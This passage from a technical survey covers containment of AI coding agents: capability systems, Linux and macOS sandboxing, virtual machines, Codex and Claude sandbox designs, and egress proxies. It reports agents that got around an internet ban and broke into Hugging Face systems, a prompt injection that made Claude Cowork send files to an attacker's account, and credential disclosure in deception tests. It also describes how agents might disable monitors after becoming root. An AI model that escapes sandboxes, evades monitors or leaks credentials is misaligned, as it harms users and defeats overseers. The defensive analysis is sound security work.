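Capsicum still relies on the whole FreeBSD kernel being correct. seL4 is a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines that uses capabilities for all its access control. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, a mathematical proof of functional correctness shows that the C code of a verified configuration behaves exactly as its specification describes. The integrity proof shows that the kernel prevents applications from changing data without authorization. For integrity to hold, whoever configures the system must not give components that are supposed to be isolated write access to each other. Some configurations also have proofs of confidentiality and availability, and a proof that the compiled machine code matches the C code. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists assumptions that include correct hardware, correct start-up code, a few hundred lines of correct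 assembly code, and no misbehaving devices that write directly to memory. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, such as the processor signals described earlier. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, adds that the verification covers only a single processor core.

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since the proof of that property was completed in 2009. This is its own count, but others can check it because the code and proofs are public. The defects found have been outside what the proofs cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a possible crash on older Arm processors when a program used an out-of-date capability for memory. In the version 17.0.0 announcement in *seL4 News*, the Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of further problems, all outside what the proofs guarantee.

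CHERI, a project of the University of Cambridge and SRI International, builds capabilities into the processor. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number giving a location in memory, and a buggy program can easily compute the wrong one. A CHERI pointer also carries the limits of the memory it may access, the permitted operations, and a hidden tag that marks it as genuine. Programs can narrow the limits but not widen them. If a program overwrites a pointer with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag, and the program can no longer use the pointer to access memory. In a harness, this could stop a bug in image-decoding code from exposing a login stored elsewhere in the same process. CHERI does not control access to files or package registries, so an operating system must still do that.

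### Three objections and how well the replies hold

Miller and colleagues respond to three common objections to capabilities, which they call myths. One, the equivalence objection, is that capabilities and access control lists are the same because both record the same access matrix. They reply that the references point in opposite directions. An access list is attached to a file and refers to subjects, so a program needs a separate way to refer to the file, such as a path. A capability is held by a subject and refers to the file, so it can both identify the file and grant access to it. They add that systems with access lists have coarse subjects, typically whole user accounts, because somebody has to keep the lists up to date, while in capability systems every running program can be a subject.

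Only part of this reply is a matter of principle. In their own comparison of the models, access lists cannot join name and right at all, but they lack fine-grained subjects only "in practice". Lampson's matrix allowed a process to be a subject. A team could create a new account for every task, give it access to the files it needs and delete it afterwards. This would be laborious, but the agent would have the same short row as under capabilities. Access lists would still give the program no way to show in a request which right it means to use, which is what the compiler lacked.

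The confinement objection is that capabilities spread out of control. Its best-known version is Boebert's 1984 argument, which Miller and colleagues retell with two programs, Alice and Bob. Bob, who handles secrets, may read from a public block of memory but not write to it, so that he can't leak anything there. Alice, who doesn't handle secrets, may write to the block. She stores her write capability in it, and Bob reads that capability and can then write secrets where anyone can see them.

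The reply is that Boebert treated capabilities as ordinary data. Nearly all capability systems have separate rights for reading data and reading capabilities. If Bob has only the right to read data from the public block, he can't read the capability Alice left there. Shapiro and Weber later formally verified that a system with such separate controls can enforce confinement.

This answers Boebert, but it limits an agent less than one might hope, because a connection that carries only data can still pass on authority, as when the build service publishes whatever the agent writes. The paper also concedes that Boebert's result holds wherever a system can't tell passing on a capability from passing on data, which is the case for the cloud key.

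The third objection, that nobody can revoke a capability, is literally true of many systems, since only the holder can remove an entry from its own list. The objects F and R get around this by leaving the capability in place but making it useless. Miller and Shapiro trace the supposed proofs that revocation is impossible to analyses that considered only how a system arranges its permissions, and so could not represent R's behavior, which ends the access.

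This method works only if the harness creates F and R before the agent gets a direct reference to the file. Requests through F may also return references to other objects, which R doesn't control unless the programmer arranged for them to be wrapped too. Ordinary Unix descriptors are awkward to revoke this way, because the intermediary would have to be another process connected by a pipe, and a program can't move to an arbitrary position in a pipe as it can in a file. seL4 avoids some of these problems by building revocation into the kernel. According to Heiser, the owner of a capability can invalidate it at any time, along with any delegated rights. Revocation can't erase what the agent has already read or undo its edits to `src/serialization.py`.

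Miller and colleagues call the second and third objections myths because they define a capability as a protected object reference, which they say is how all the major systems work. They accept that both objections are correct if capabilities are like keys that anyone may copy and give away. Their definition fits the history of operating systems, but many of the credentials that agents use today are copyable keys, so a developer who wants to limit an agent should check which model applies to each right.

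### Rewriting the software

Watson and colleagues themselves name programmability as the largest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches. Splitting a program into sandboxed parts turns it into several programs that exchange messages, which are harder to write and debug. The compression-level bug in `gzip` is an example, because the compiler reported no error and the program still produced valid files.

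Agents make capability mode harder to use. The developers of `tcpdump` know which files it opens, but a coding agent may run any program on the machine, and nobody is going to adapt every program that a model might choose. For example, `cat README.md`, the sample command from Codex, would fail in capability mode with an unmodified `cat`, because `cat` looks up the file by name in the current folder.

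Changing the shell, the program that starts other programs, looks more promising. Watson and colleagues discuss Plash, an experimental shell that keeps the user's full rights but starts each command in a sandbox with access to only the files it needs. Existing programs can keep using their usual file operations, which Plash translates into capabilities. A harness is in a similar position, since it also starts the agent's commands. But someone still has to work out which files each command needs, which is hard for `pytest` because it may load libraries from all over the disk.

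seL4 asks for much more rewriting, because it has no file system, networking or device drivers of its own. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes" and says that most successful projects so far have involved its creators or hired several graduates of their university. A team could avoid the rewriting by running Linux in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. The kernel would then isolate that machine from others, but the agent would have all its old ambient authority inside it.

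### Handing out the first capabilities

Programs can pass capabilities to one another, but somebody has to set up the first ones. When seL4 starts, it gives one initial process the capabilities for all free memory, and that process divides them among the rest. The kernel's proofs don't show that it divides them sensibly. For some configurations, the seL4 Foundation offers a language for describing which capabilities each process should hold, and a start-up program proven to set the system up to match. People still have to decide what the description should say. Describing the system in advance suits a car or a drone, whose parts have fixed jobs, much better than an agent whose needs change halfway through a task.

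Under Capsicum, a program usually starts with all of the user's rights, opens what it needs and then gives up the rest, so the program's author decides which rights it keeps. This keeps the rules next to the code that depends on them, so the two can't become inconsistent. The drawback, as Watson and colleagues acknowledge, is that there is no separate statement of the rules to inspect. A developer who wanted to know which rights a harness gives its agent would have to read the harness's code or examine the running process.

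The user can also decide which files an application may access without noticing that they are doing so. In a design called a powerbox, the window for choosing a file runs with the user's full rights, and the application gets a capability only for the file that the user picks. Choosing the file also grants access to it, so the user doesn't have to answer a separate permission prompt. This is an elegant solution for a text editor, but a developer who asks an agent in plain English to fix the time-out option doesn't pick any files, and may not know that `src/serialization.py` is involved.

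Somebody or something has to pick the file instead. If the model picks it, a comment planted in the source code can influence which rights the agent gets. If the harness hands over the whole project folder, the agent also gets every other file in it, including `notes/packaging.md`. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes capabilities tied to the intent of a task, which would limit both the resources an agent may use and the context in which it may cause an outside effect. Such a system would still need a trustworthy way to turn an English sentence into a list of rights, which Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor and its successors never had to do.

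## Namespaces and sandboxes in operating systems

Most sandboxes for agents have to work with existing, unmodified programs. An operating system can restrict such a program by changing which resources it can name, filtering its system calls, or running it on a separate kernel. Products often combine these methods.

### Changing what a program can name

Capsicum's capability mode stops file paths from working. A milder approach leaves paths working but changes what they lead to. Plan 9, a research operating system from Bell Labs, used this approach extensively. *Designing Plan 9* (Pike, Presotto and colleagues, 1990) describes a system of separate machines joined by a single file-oriented protocol, along with operations on local namespaces.

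Each Plan 9 process has its own namespace, the tree of files it sees, whereas on most systems of the time every program saw the same tree. A process can share its namespace with the processes it starts or give them a copy. It builds the namespace with `mount`, which attaches a tree of files that a server provides, and `bind`, which makes an existing file or folder appear in another place. If a process with a copy changes what `/bin` leads to, the change doesn't affect any other process.

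Plan 9 presents almost everything as files, so a process's namespace affects far more than its access to documents. A program uses the network through files in `/net` and reads the keyboard through `/dev/cons`. Every window has its own `/dev/cons`, so the same program can run in two windows without either copy receiving what the user types into the other. A process with no `/net` in its namespace has no name for the network.

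Hiding a name restricts a program only if the program can't put the name back. In Plan 9, a process whose namespace leaves out the network may be able to attach it again, because the kernel gives its built-in devices special names that begin with `#`. A parent process can prevent this by setting a flag that disables those names and any further mounts. Plan 9's namespaces mostly let people arrange the system to suit their work, and restriction wasn't the main aim. *The Use of Name Spaces in Plan 9* (Pike, Presotto and colleagues, 1992) gives the system's goal as production-quality software development and general computing.

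Linux has a separate kind of namespace for each sort of shared resource. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* defines a namespace as a wrapper around a global resource that makes the processes inside appear to have their own copy of it. A container is a group of processes running in a set of these namespaces, usually with its own file tree. Four kinds matter most for agents:

| Namespace | What it isolates | What an agent's process could do without it |
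|---|---|---|
| Mount | Mount points, and so the visible file tree | Open the cloud key by its path |
| Process | Process IDs | Find the developer's editor and stop it |
| Network | Network devices, addresses and ports | Contact any server |
| User | User and group IDs | Act under the developer's own identity |

User namespaces also make other namespaces easier to use. Changing mounts normally requires root, but a process can be root inside its user namespace while having only the developer's ordinary permissions on the rest of the machine. A harness can therefore build a sandbox without an administrator's password. However, this also lets ordinary programs reach kernel code that only root could reach before, so some Linux distributions restrict user namespaces.

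On Linux, Codex builds its sandbox with a small tool called bubblewrap, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox* as it stood in June 2026. If the tool is missing, Codex uses a bundled helper, which can't start without unprivileged user namespaces. OpenAI advises installing the distribution's own copy of bubblewrap, but also gives the command that removes the restriction on these namespaces. The command applies to the whole machine, so a developer who runs it to sandbox the agent weakens a protection against every program.

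### A file view for the time-out task

A harness could use bubblewrap to build a file tree with only what the time-out task needs:

1. Start a process in new mount, process, network and user namespaces, with an empty temporary folder as the root of its file tree.
2. Mount the computer's `/usr` folder read-only, which supplies Python, `pytest` and their libraries.
3. Add a private `/tmp`, a minimal set of devices, and a new `/proc`, the folder through which Linux lists running processes. The old `/proc` would still list every process on the machine.
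4. Mount the test file read-only under `/work/tests`.
5. Mount the two source files under `/work/src`, with permission to write.
6. Run `pytest` in `/work`.

The process then gets these results:

| What the process asks for | What it gets |
|---|---|
| `src/api.py` or `src/serialization.py` | The real file, to read and write |
| The test file | The real file, to read only |
| `notes/packaging.md` | "No such file or directory" |
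| `~/.aws/credentials` | "No such file or directory" |
| The package registry | No route to the network |

The sandbox leaves the cloud key out of the process's view instead of denying access to it, so the process can't learn that the developer has one. The view works much like a C-list whose entries have path names, except that every program in the sandbox shares the whole list. `pytest` and any code in the test file can therefore write to both source files.

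Such an exact view breaks easily. Many editing tools save a file by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one, which fails on Linux if the old file is a mount point. `pytest` also tries to save a cache in the project and prints a warning if it can't. The easy fix, which most products use, is to mount all of `src` or the whole project as writable, but this also gives the agent access to `notes/packaging.md`.

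Exceptions inside a writable folder depend on mount order. *Codex CLI Split Permissions* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an example in which the agent may write to `/repo`, may not see `/repo/secrets`, but may read `/repo/secrets/public-keys`. Codex sorts the rules from the broadest folder to the narrowest and mounts them in that order, so each exception covers part of an earlier mount. In the opposite order, the mount for `/repo` would cover both exceptions and make the secrets visible again.

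Mounts can make a file absent, readable or writable, but they can't express "append only" or "no more than ten changes", as a capability's intermediary can. A network namespace is cruder still, because a new one has no connection to the outside, and the harness has to add a proxy to allow only a few hosts. Network namespaces also don't block Unix sockets that appear as files, which programs on one machine use to talk to each other. If the file view includes the socket of a powerful service, the agent can use that service to do things the agent can't do itself. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* leaves access to all such sockets off by default and advises turning it on only in trusted environments.

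### Filtering requests to the kernel

A program can do very little without making system calls, which are requests to the kernel. For example, it calls `openat` to open a file and `connect` to reach a server. Linux has more than 300 system calls. Filters block some of a program's calls without changing what the names it uses refer to.

The Linux feature seccomp filters system calls. Before running a command, the harness installs a small filter program, which the kernel runs on every system call the command makes. The filter receives the call's number and the raw values of its arguments, and its return value determines whether the kernel allows the call, returns an error or kills the process. Any processes the command starts inherit the filter, and none of them can remove it.

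Raw argument values are enough for some seccomp rules but not others. To open a network connection, a program first calls `socket`, and one argument is a number for the address type. The filter can check that number to allow Unix sockets and block internet ones. But the path given to `openat` is text in the program's memory, and the filter receives only its location, so it can't distinguish a request for `src/api.py` from a request for the cloud key. The address given to `connect` is also in memory, so the filter can't allow one server and block the rest. Letting the filter read the memory wouldn't be safe, because another part of the program could change the contents after the check and before the kernel used them.

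Landlock, which Linux added in 2021, provides the missing control over file access. A process lists the folders it will need and what it may do in each, then asks the kernel to enforce the list. The process needs no administrator rights, and it can add stricter lists later but can't loosen the restrictions. The harness can do this in a new process just before that process runs `pytest`, so `pytest` itself needs no changes. Later versions of Landlock can also limit which TCP ports a process may use. A port is a number that identifies a service on a machine, and nearly all websites use port 443, so a port rule can't distinguish the package registry from other sites.

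In Landlock's original design, rules only grant access. If a rule allows writing to the project folder, it also allows writing to the `.git` folder inside it, and no other rule can remove that access. To protect `.git`, the harness would have to list everything else in the project, and the agent then couldn't create a new file at the top level. The first version also didn't restrict some operations, including the one that reports a file's size and date, so a process could still detect that the cloud key existed.

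Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network. By the following June, OpenAI's documentation described bubblewrap instead. One reason may be that bubblewrap makes it easier to add exceptions, such as a read-only mount over `.git`.

Seatbelt, the filter in macOS, has a richer language for rules. The harness writes a profile and starts the command under it. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, gives a simplified version of the profile that Codex generates. A similar one for the time-out task, with the cloud key's folder added, might contain these lines:

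```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process*)
(allow file-read*)
(deny file-read* (subpath "/Users/dev/.aws"))
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/dev/project"))
(deny file-write* (subpath "/Users/dev/project/.git"))
(deny network*)
```

Later rules override earlier ones, so exceptions are simple to write. The profile starts by denying everything, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. But the fourth line allows reading the whole disk, so the developer has to remember to block access to each secret. Apple publishes no full reference for the profile language and has deprecated `sandbox-exec`, the command Codex uses to apply the profile. Several products therefore depend on an interface that Apple could withdraw.

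The open-source tool Nono applies Landlock and Seatbelt to any agent, regardless of vendor, and the limits last as long as the process runs. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) warns that an agent with too many permissions keeps every key it received under any kind of isolation, including a container or a virtual machine.

### Giving the program another kernel

Namespaces, seccomp, Landlock and Seatbelt all run inside the kernel they protect, so a bug elsewhere in that kernel can defeat them. The whole kernel therefore remains in the trusted computing base. A seccomp filter reduces the risk by making some of the buggy code unreachable. Having a different kernel handle the program's system calls reduces it further.

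gVisor, from Google, is an ordinary program that acts as a kernel for other programs. When a sandboxed process makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and carries it out in its own code. It is written in Go, a language that rules out many common memory errors. gVisor still needs the real kernel for some things, such as getting memory, but it uses a much smaller set of system calls, and a seccomp filter blocks the others. An attacker would usually need a flaw in gVisor and then another in the part of the real kernel that gVisor can reach. In exchange, programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and a few need Linux features that gVisor doesn't have.

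A virtual machine runs a complete second kernel on simulated hardware. The hypervisor, the software that runs the machine, handles memory, processor time and a few simulated devices rather than requests such as "open this file", so the boundary is narrower. The guest can't see the host's files unless someone mounts a folder into it. The machine's security depends on the hypervisor, the simulated devices and the code that serves any shared folders. Anthropic warns that the folder-sharing code must follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other places, before it checks whether a path lies inside the shared folder.

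Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* recommends microVMs, stripped-down virtual machines that have their own kernels and start in hundreds of milliseconds, faster than virtual machines used to. Its reason is that containers share the host's kernel, and recent kernel flaws have let ordinary users become root. It also lists some annoyances, including that the default memory is too small for some work and that the microVM starts as root regardless of which user the container's settings name.

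Docker, the company that popularized containers, has also moved toward microVMs. According to Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026), Docker's president said that containers "weren't designed for the level of isolation AI agents demand". He was announcing a microVM product at the time, but his point is sound because containers share the host's kernel.

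Running a program on a separate kernel does not by itself limit what the program can reach. *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces*, a guide on Google's developer forum, includes a test script for code running under gVisor. The script reads `/proc/version` to confirm which kernel it is running on, tries to get credentials from the cloud provider's internal server, and tries to load a public website. The credentials request should fail, but the website should load, so an agent in that sandbox is strongly isolated but can still reach the internet.

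The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it decides on | What must be correct | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux namespaces | Which resources have names | The whole kernel, and the harness's list of mounts | Limits on how a program uses a writable file |
| seccomp | System call numbers and raw arguments | The kernel code still reachable, and the filter | Rules about particular files or servers |
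| Landlock | Folders, files and TCP ports | The whole kernel | In its original design, an exception inside an allowed folder |
| Seatbelt | Operations on files, processes and the network | The macOS kernel and the profile | What a permitted change means |
| gVisor | Every system call, using its own code | gVisor, and the host calls it uses | Which of the visible files a task needs |
| Virtual machine | Memory, simulated devices and shared folders | The hypervisor, devices and folder sharing | Differences between programs inside the guest |

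Both security researchers and AI models have breached sandboxes in practice. Little independent testing compares the products. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* (2026) reports a trial of four sandboxes against six kinds of attack, on a made-up project containing a file full of keys. None blocked everything, though the testers considered each better than no sandbox. Two of the four were TNG's own, so the trial's ranking matters less than its general finding.

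### What Codex allows on a laptop

Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, describes the defaults in November 2026. Commands can write to the workspace, normally the project folder, but Codex keeps the `.git` and `.codex` folders inside it read-only. They can read broadly across the disk, and they have no network access. OpenAI's documentation adds that the limits also apply to any programs a command starts, such as a package manager or a test runner. On the developer's laptop, that gives these results:

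| What a command tries to do | Result under the defaults |
|---|---|
| Change `src/serialization.py` | Succeeds |
| Read `notes/packaging.md` | Succeeds |
| Read `~/.aws/credentials` | Succeeds, unless the developer has denied it |
| Change the developer's shell settings | Fails, because they are outside the workspace |
| Save a commit with Git | Fails, because Git must write to `.git` |
| Publish a package | Fails, because there is no network |

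When a command fails for one of these reasons, Codex can ask the developer for approval to run it outside the sandbox.

Turning off the network doesn't make the cloud key safe to read. The command that reads the key can't send it anywhere, but the harness, which runs outside the sandbox, sends the command's output to OpenAI's servers with the next prompt. The command could also copy the key into a source file, which the developer might later push to the shared repository. A developer can block reads of the key by setting its path, or a pattern that matches it, to "none".

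Codex's Linux sandbox protects a project's `.codex` folder with a read-only mount, but a mount can only cover a path that exists. If the folder is missing, the sandbox also has to block its creation, or a command could create it and fill it with its own settings.

Windows needed a separate design, which OpenAI says it built after rejecting all the existing options. According to InfoQ (2026), the earlier version created an artificial identity called "sandbox-write", added it to the workspace's access control lists, and ran commands with a token that could write only where that identity could. The later version runs commands under dedicated local accounts, such as `CodexSandboxOffline`, so that firewall rules can control the commands' network access. This is the remedy of giving the agent its own row in Lampson's matrix, and it fits Windows because file permissions and firewall rules can both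 refer to accounts.

### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic published an account of how it contains its model Claude in three products. The containment methods differ mainly in who has to understand the boundary.

| Product | Where commands run | User files within reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | None on the user's machine | Nothing persists after the session |
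| Claude Code, for developers | The user's machine, under Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Reads allowed broadly, writes in the workspace | The user must judge shell commands |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user has mounted | A full machine has to start |

In the chat service, the boundary mostly protects Anthropic and its other customers. Anthropic says most of the work before launch was conventional security engineering, and that it focused its reviews on its own newer code around gVisor because attackers had tested gVisor for much longer.

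Claude Code at first had no sandbox. It could read files freely but needed approval to write files, run commands or use the network, and users soon tired of the prompts. Anthropic then added the local sandbox, and reports that permission prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic's figure shows that most of the actions developers had been approving could run inside the sandbox, but it doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevents. Anthropic also published the sandbox's code, so outsiders can inspect it.

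Cowork's users are less likely to know what a shell command does, so Anthropic chose a boundary that doesn't rely on their judgment: a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel and process list. The user's credentials stay outside it. Users can mount a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without deletion. The last mode, which ordinary mounts don't offer, is useful but doesn't protect a document's contents if the agent is allowed to overwrite them.

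Anthropic initially ran Cowork's whole agent, including the harness, inside a virtual machine, so no program outside could grant an exception. In Claude Code, by contrast, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside, and an injected prompt or a tired user can lead it to let a command run outside. But Cowork stopped working entirely if its virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the harness outside and kept code execution inside. Anthropic says the effect on security was minimal.

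Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, argues for running the agent outside the sandbox from the beginning. In his three prototypes, Claude Code or another agent runs on a Mac as usual, but its commands go to a separate Linux system that can access only the folders the user mounts. He says this stops the agent from modifying itself or its immediate surroundings and makes the boundary easier to audit. He also points out that the protection doesn't depend on any model's judgment, which matters more for cheap models that attackers can fool easily.

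Both arrangements keep commands away from the rest of the disk. A harness outside the sandbox is safe from the commands it runs, but it has the user's rights, and any option it has to run a command on the host lets that command bypass the sandbox. Removing that option probably matters more than where the harness runs. Willison's setup for one of the agents does this by turning off the agent's built-in tools.

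A virtual machine isn't right for every developer either. Someone writing a Mac application can't build it in a Linux guest, because the tools exist only on the host.

### Files that other programs run later

Every sandbox described so far restricts a process while it runs. The files it leaves behind have no such restrictions. Let *W* be the set of files that the agent can write, and *X* the set of files that programs outside the sandbox will run or read as settings. The agent gains authority outside the sandbox through any file in both sets, and the only way to rule this out is to ensure that

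*W* ∩ *X* = ∅

Some of the files that can let a sandboxed agent run code outside its sandbox are easy to overlook. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* mentions shell settings that run whenever the developer opens a terminal, and "hooks", commands that a coding agent runs automatically at certain moments. Hooks and the start-up commands for connected tools often run outside any sandbox. NVIDIA's security team therefore considers it mandatory to block writes to anything outside the workspace and to agents' configuration files wherever they are. It says that users shouldn't be able to approve changes to these configuration files through the agent, and should have to edit them by hand.

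Codex protects `.git` and `.codex` because of this danger. Git can run scripts stored in `.git` when a developer commits, and `.codex` holds the agent's own settings. But Codex protects these directories as listed exceptions, and no vendor can list every file that poses the same risk. Bolin discusses a file in `node_modules/prettier`, where many JavaScript projects keep a code formatter. The file is in the workspace, so a sandboxed command can change it, and the developer's editor may then run the formatter outside the sandbox. Test settings, build scripts and editor tasks raise the same problem.

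A coding agent can always write some files that people will later run outside the sandbox, such as `src/serialization.py`. A virtual machine doesn't change this, because the guest and host share the project folder, and the host's editor and terminal read whatever the guest has written.

A developer can reduce the overlap, though. NVIDIA recommends running the entire code editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox, so that far fewer programs run outside it. The developer could also run the tests only in the sandbox, have the agent work on a copy of the project, and read the changes before merging them. In the two-file time-out task, reading the changes takes a minute, and a change to a formatter's files would stand out. It would be much harder to notice among several hundred changed files.

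Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's contents before the user had agreed to trust the folder. The sandbox around the agent's commands couldn't prevent this because the harness itself was acting, before the agent had run any commands. Anthropic fixed the flaws by changing Claude Code so that it doesn't read the project's settings until the user agrees to trust the folder.

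### What the defenders can't see

Companies often install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to monitor running programs for signs of an attack. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Cowork runs Claude in a virtual machine, and the boundary that confines Claude also blocks the monitoring software, which can detect only a single opaque process. Anthropic currently lets administrators export logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

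Linux namespaces have less of this problem because the host can see every process in the sandbox and the files it opens, even though those processes can't see the host's. A company that wants both a separate kernel and live monitoring could put a monitor inside the guest. An agent that became root there might be able to disable the monitor, so the company would also need evidence from outside, such as a record of network connections. Anthropic also plans for the possibility that an agent becomes root. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest's kernel and would keep working if that happened.

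### When the sandbox doesn't start

GitLab, a service for storing and building software, runs agents as automated jobs on its customers' servers. It runs each job inside a sandbox, using code that Anthropic published. The job can write to its working folder and `/tmp`, can't read the folder that holds login keys for remote machines, and can contact only a short list of destinations.

The wrapping needs user and mount namespaces, but jobs often run in containers that aren't allowed to create them. If the sandbox software is missing or can't create the namespaces, the job runs anyway without the network rules, so the agent can contact anything that the server can. The log shows a warning, but nobody has a reason to read the log of a job that works. As GitLab says, a job can "run fine and still be unprotected." Fail-safe defaults are meant to prevent this.

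Since version 19.6, administrators have been able to tick a box labelled "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes jobs fail instead. The setting covers every project in the group, and a project can't turn it off in its own configuration file.

GitLab acknowledges one gap. The check only looks for a command called `srt`, the name of the sandbox program. A project that supplies its own container image or set-up script also controls which program has that name, so the check can pass without any isolation. The project's owners can therefore alter part of the mechanism that is supposed to restrict their jobs, which a reference monitor must not allow. GitLab suggests limiting network traffic on the server that runs the job, for example with a firewall, which works whatever is in the image.

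Users can also turn the sandbox off, which OpenAI's managed settings can prevent. OpenAI describes a rule for its own staff that lets Codex run only in read-only or workspace-write mode, which removes the full-access option. An organization needs both kinds of rule, because a developer in a hurry or a server with the wrong privileges can leave an agent with the same rights it would have without a sandbox.

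## Network access and credentials

The time-out task needs no network access, so a developer can keep Codex's default, which blocks all connections. Many other tasks do need it. For example, the developer might ask the agent to read the bug report on GitHub, which hosts the team's shared repository, and to install a newer version of a library from a package registry.

An agent that can connect to GitHub with a suitable login can read issues, add code, change who has access and delete the whole repository. The sandbox on the laptop can't control these actions because they happen on other machines. The agent's authority therefore includes everything the service will do in response to its requests, even though the sandbox grants only permission to connect.

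A service can also pass requests on to other machines. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in cybersecurity tests got around a ban on internet access through a package service that OpenAI let them use, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

### An egress proxy, step by step

An egress allowlist is the list of network destinations that a sandboxed program may contact. A proxy, which is a program that passes on other programs' network traffic, usually enforces the list from outside the sandbox. Anthropic uses this arrangement in Claude Code. If the agent runs `pip`, Python's package installer, it works roughly like this:

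1. The harness starts `pip` in a sandbox whose only way out is a local socket connected to the proxy.
2. `pip` asks the proxy for a connection to `pypi.org`, Python's public package registry.
3. The proxy looks for that name on the allowlist. If the name is missing, the proxy refuses or asks the developer.
4. If the name is on the list, the proxy opens a connection to the server and copies data in both directions.
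5. `pip` and the server encrypt their traffic with TLS, the standard protocol for secure web connections. From then on, the proxy handles only data that it can't read.

The installation would still fail if the allowlist contained only `pypi.org`, because the registry keeps its package files on another host. Allowlists tend to grow this way. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict security rules, uses a list of 205 domains adapted from the default allowlist for the web version of Claude Code.

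The proxy works only if programs can't bypass it. In *Permission Denied*, a firewall rule tied to the agent's user account rejects any traffic that doesn't go through the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent starts. The list also has to contain names rather than numeric addresses. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many machines), explains that outside services change addresses too often for address rules to be enough.

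### Rules on destination, operation and account

A web request has a host name, a method, a path and usually a credential that identifies an account. The method states the kind of operation. `GET` asks for information, for instance, and `DELETE` removes something. The path identifies the resource on that host. A proxy can base its rules on any of these parts:

| Rule on | Example | What it can't tell apart |
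|---|---|---|
| Destination | Allow `api.github.com` | Reading an issue and deleting a repository |
| Method and path | Allow `GET` for the issues of one repository | Two accounts that use the same path |
| Account | Allow only the token issued for this session | Helpful and harmful requests on that account |

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks connections based on the requested host name and doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can enforce only the rule in the top row. The other two rules require the proxy to read the request.

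To do so, the proxy gives `pip` its own certificate in place of the registry's. It decrypts the request, checks it, and encrypts it again for the real server. `pip` accepts the substitute only if someone has set up the sandbox to trust it. Cloudflare, which runs a large network of servers for other people's websites and programs, also rents out sandboxes for agents. According to its *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps the private key outside the sandbox. The drawback of this method is that the proxy can read everything the agent sends, including passwords, so a flaw in the proxy is much more serious.

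OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an optional setting that limits an agent's HTTP requests to `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS`, which by convention only retrieve information. This stops the agent from changing most things on a well-designed service. It is much less useful for keeping secrets, because the agent can still put text from a private file in the path of a request.

### An approved destination and the wrong account

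Claude Cowork doesn't work without Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, so the API has to be on its allowlist. Anthropic reports a case in which instructions planted in a user's workspace led Claude to send files through the API to an attacker's account. The proxy allowed this because it checked only the data's destination, not whose account was being used.

Let *H* be the set of hosts on an allowlist, *F*(*h*) the functions that host *h* offers, and *A*(*h*) the accounts that exist there. A rule on destination alone permits every combination in

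{(*h*, *f*, *a*) : *h* ∈ *H*, *f* ∈ *F*(*h*), *a* ∈ *A*(*h*)}

Credentials limit which of these combinations will actually work, but the allowlist doesn't. On a public service, *A*(*h*) includes the accounts of complete strangers.

Anthropic's fix reduces *A*(*h*) to one account. A new proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine intercepts traffic to the API and forwards only requests that carry the token issued to that machine for the session, rejecting even other valid credentials. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere. The session token has fewer rights than the user's own login and can be revoked without affecting that login.

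Anthropic explains that the check couldn't run on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer. That doesn't obviously rule out running the check on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine. If the agent becomes root inside the virtual machine, it may be able to tamper with a proxy running there.

Anthropic concludes that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a destination filter, because it gives access to every function the domain offers. The old entry wasn't quite a capability under the stricter definition used in operating systems. It let every program in the virtual machine contact a host, but the right to do anything there came from whatever credential the request contained. In Hardy's compiler, a file's name was similarly separate from the right to write to it. The repaired rule is closer to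 a capability because it ties the destination to one account.

The same reading applies to the developer's entry for GitHub. Docker warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` permits access to anything on it, including user-posted material, and that agents could use the domain to leak data. The access this entry grants can also expand without any change to the list, since a remote service can add functions at any time.

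### Why the user's wishes are not a sufficient test

Releasing a credential only when the user wants the agent to use it probably isn't enough. In Anthropic's exercise with a deceived employee, Claude Code disclosed cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the figure measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how often such deceptions succeed in general. Even one success would have shown that such a deception can work. Anthropic says that limits on network traffic block such a transfer regardless of anyone's intent. Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach also works, but an agent that reads bug reports on a private GitHub repository needs some way to log in.

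### Using a key without holding it

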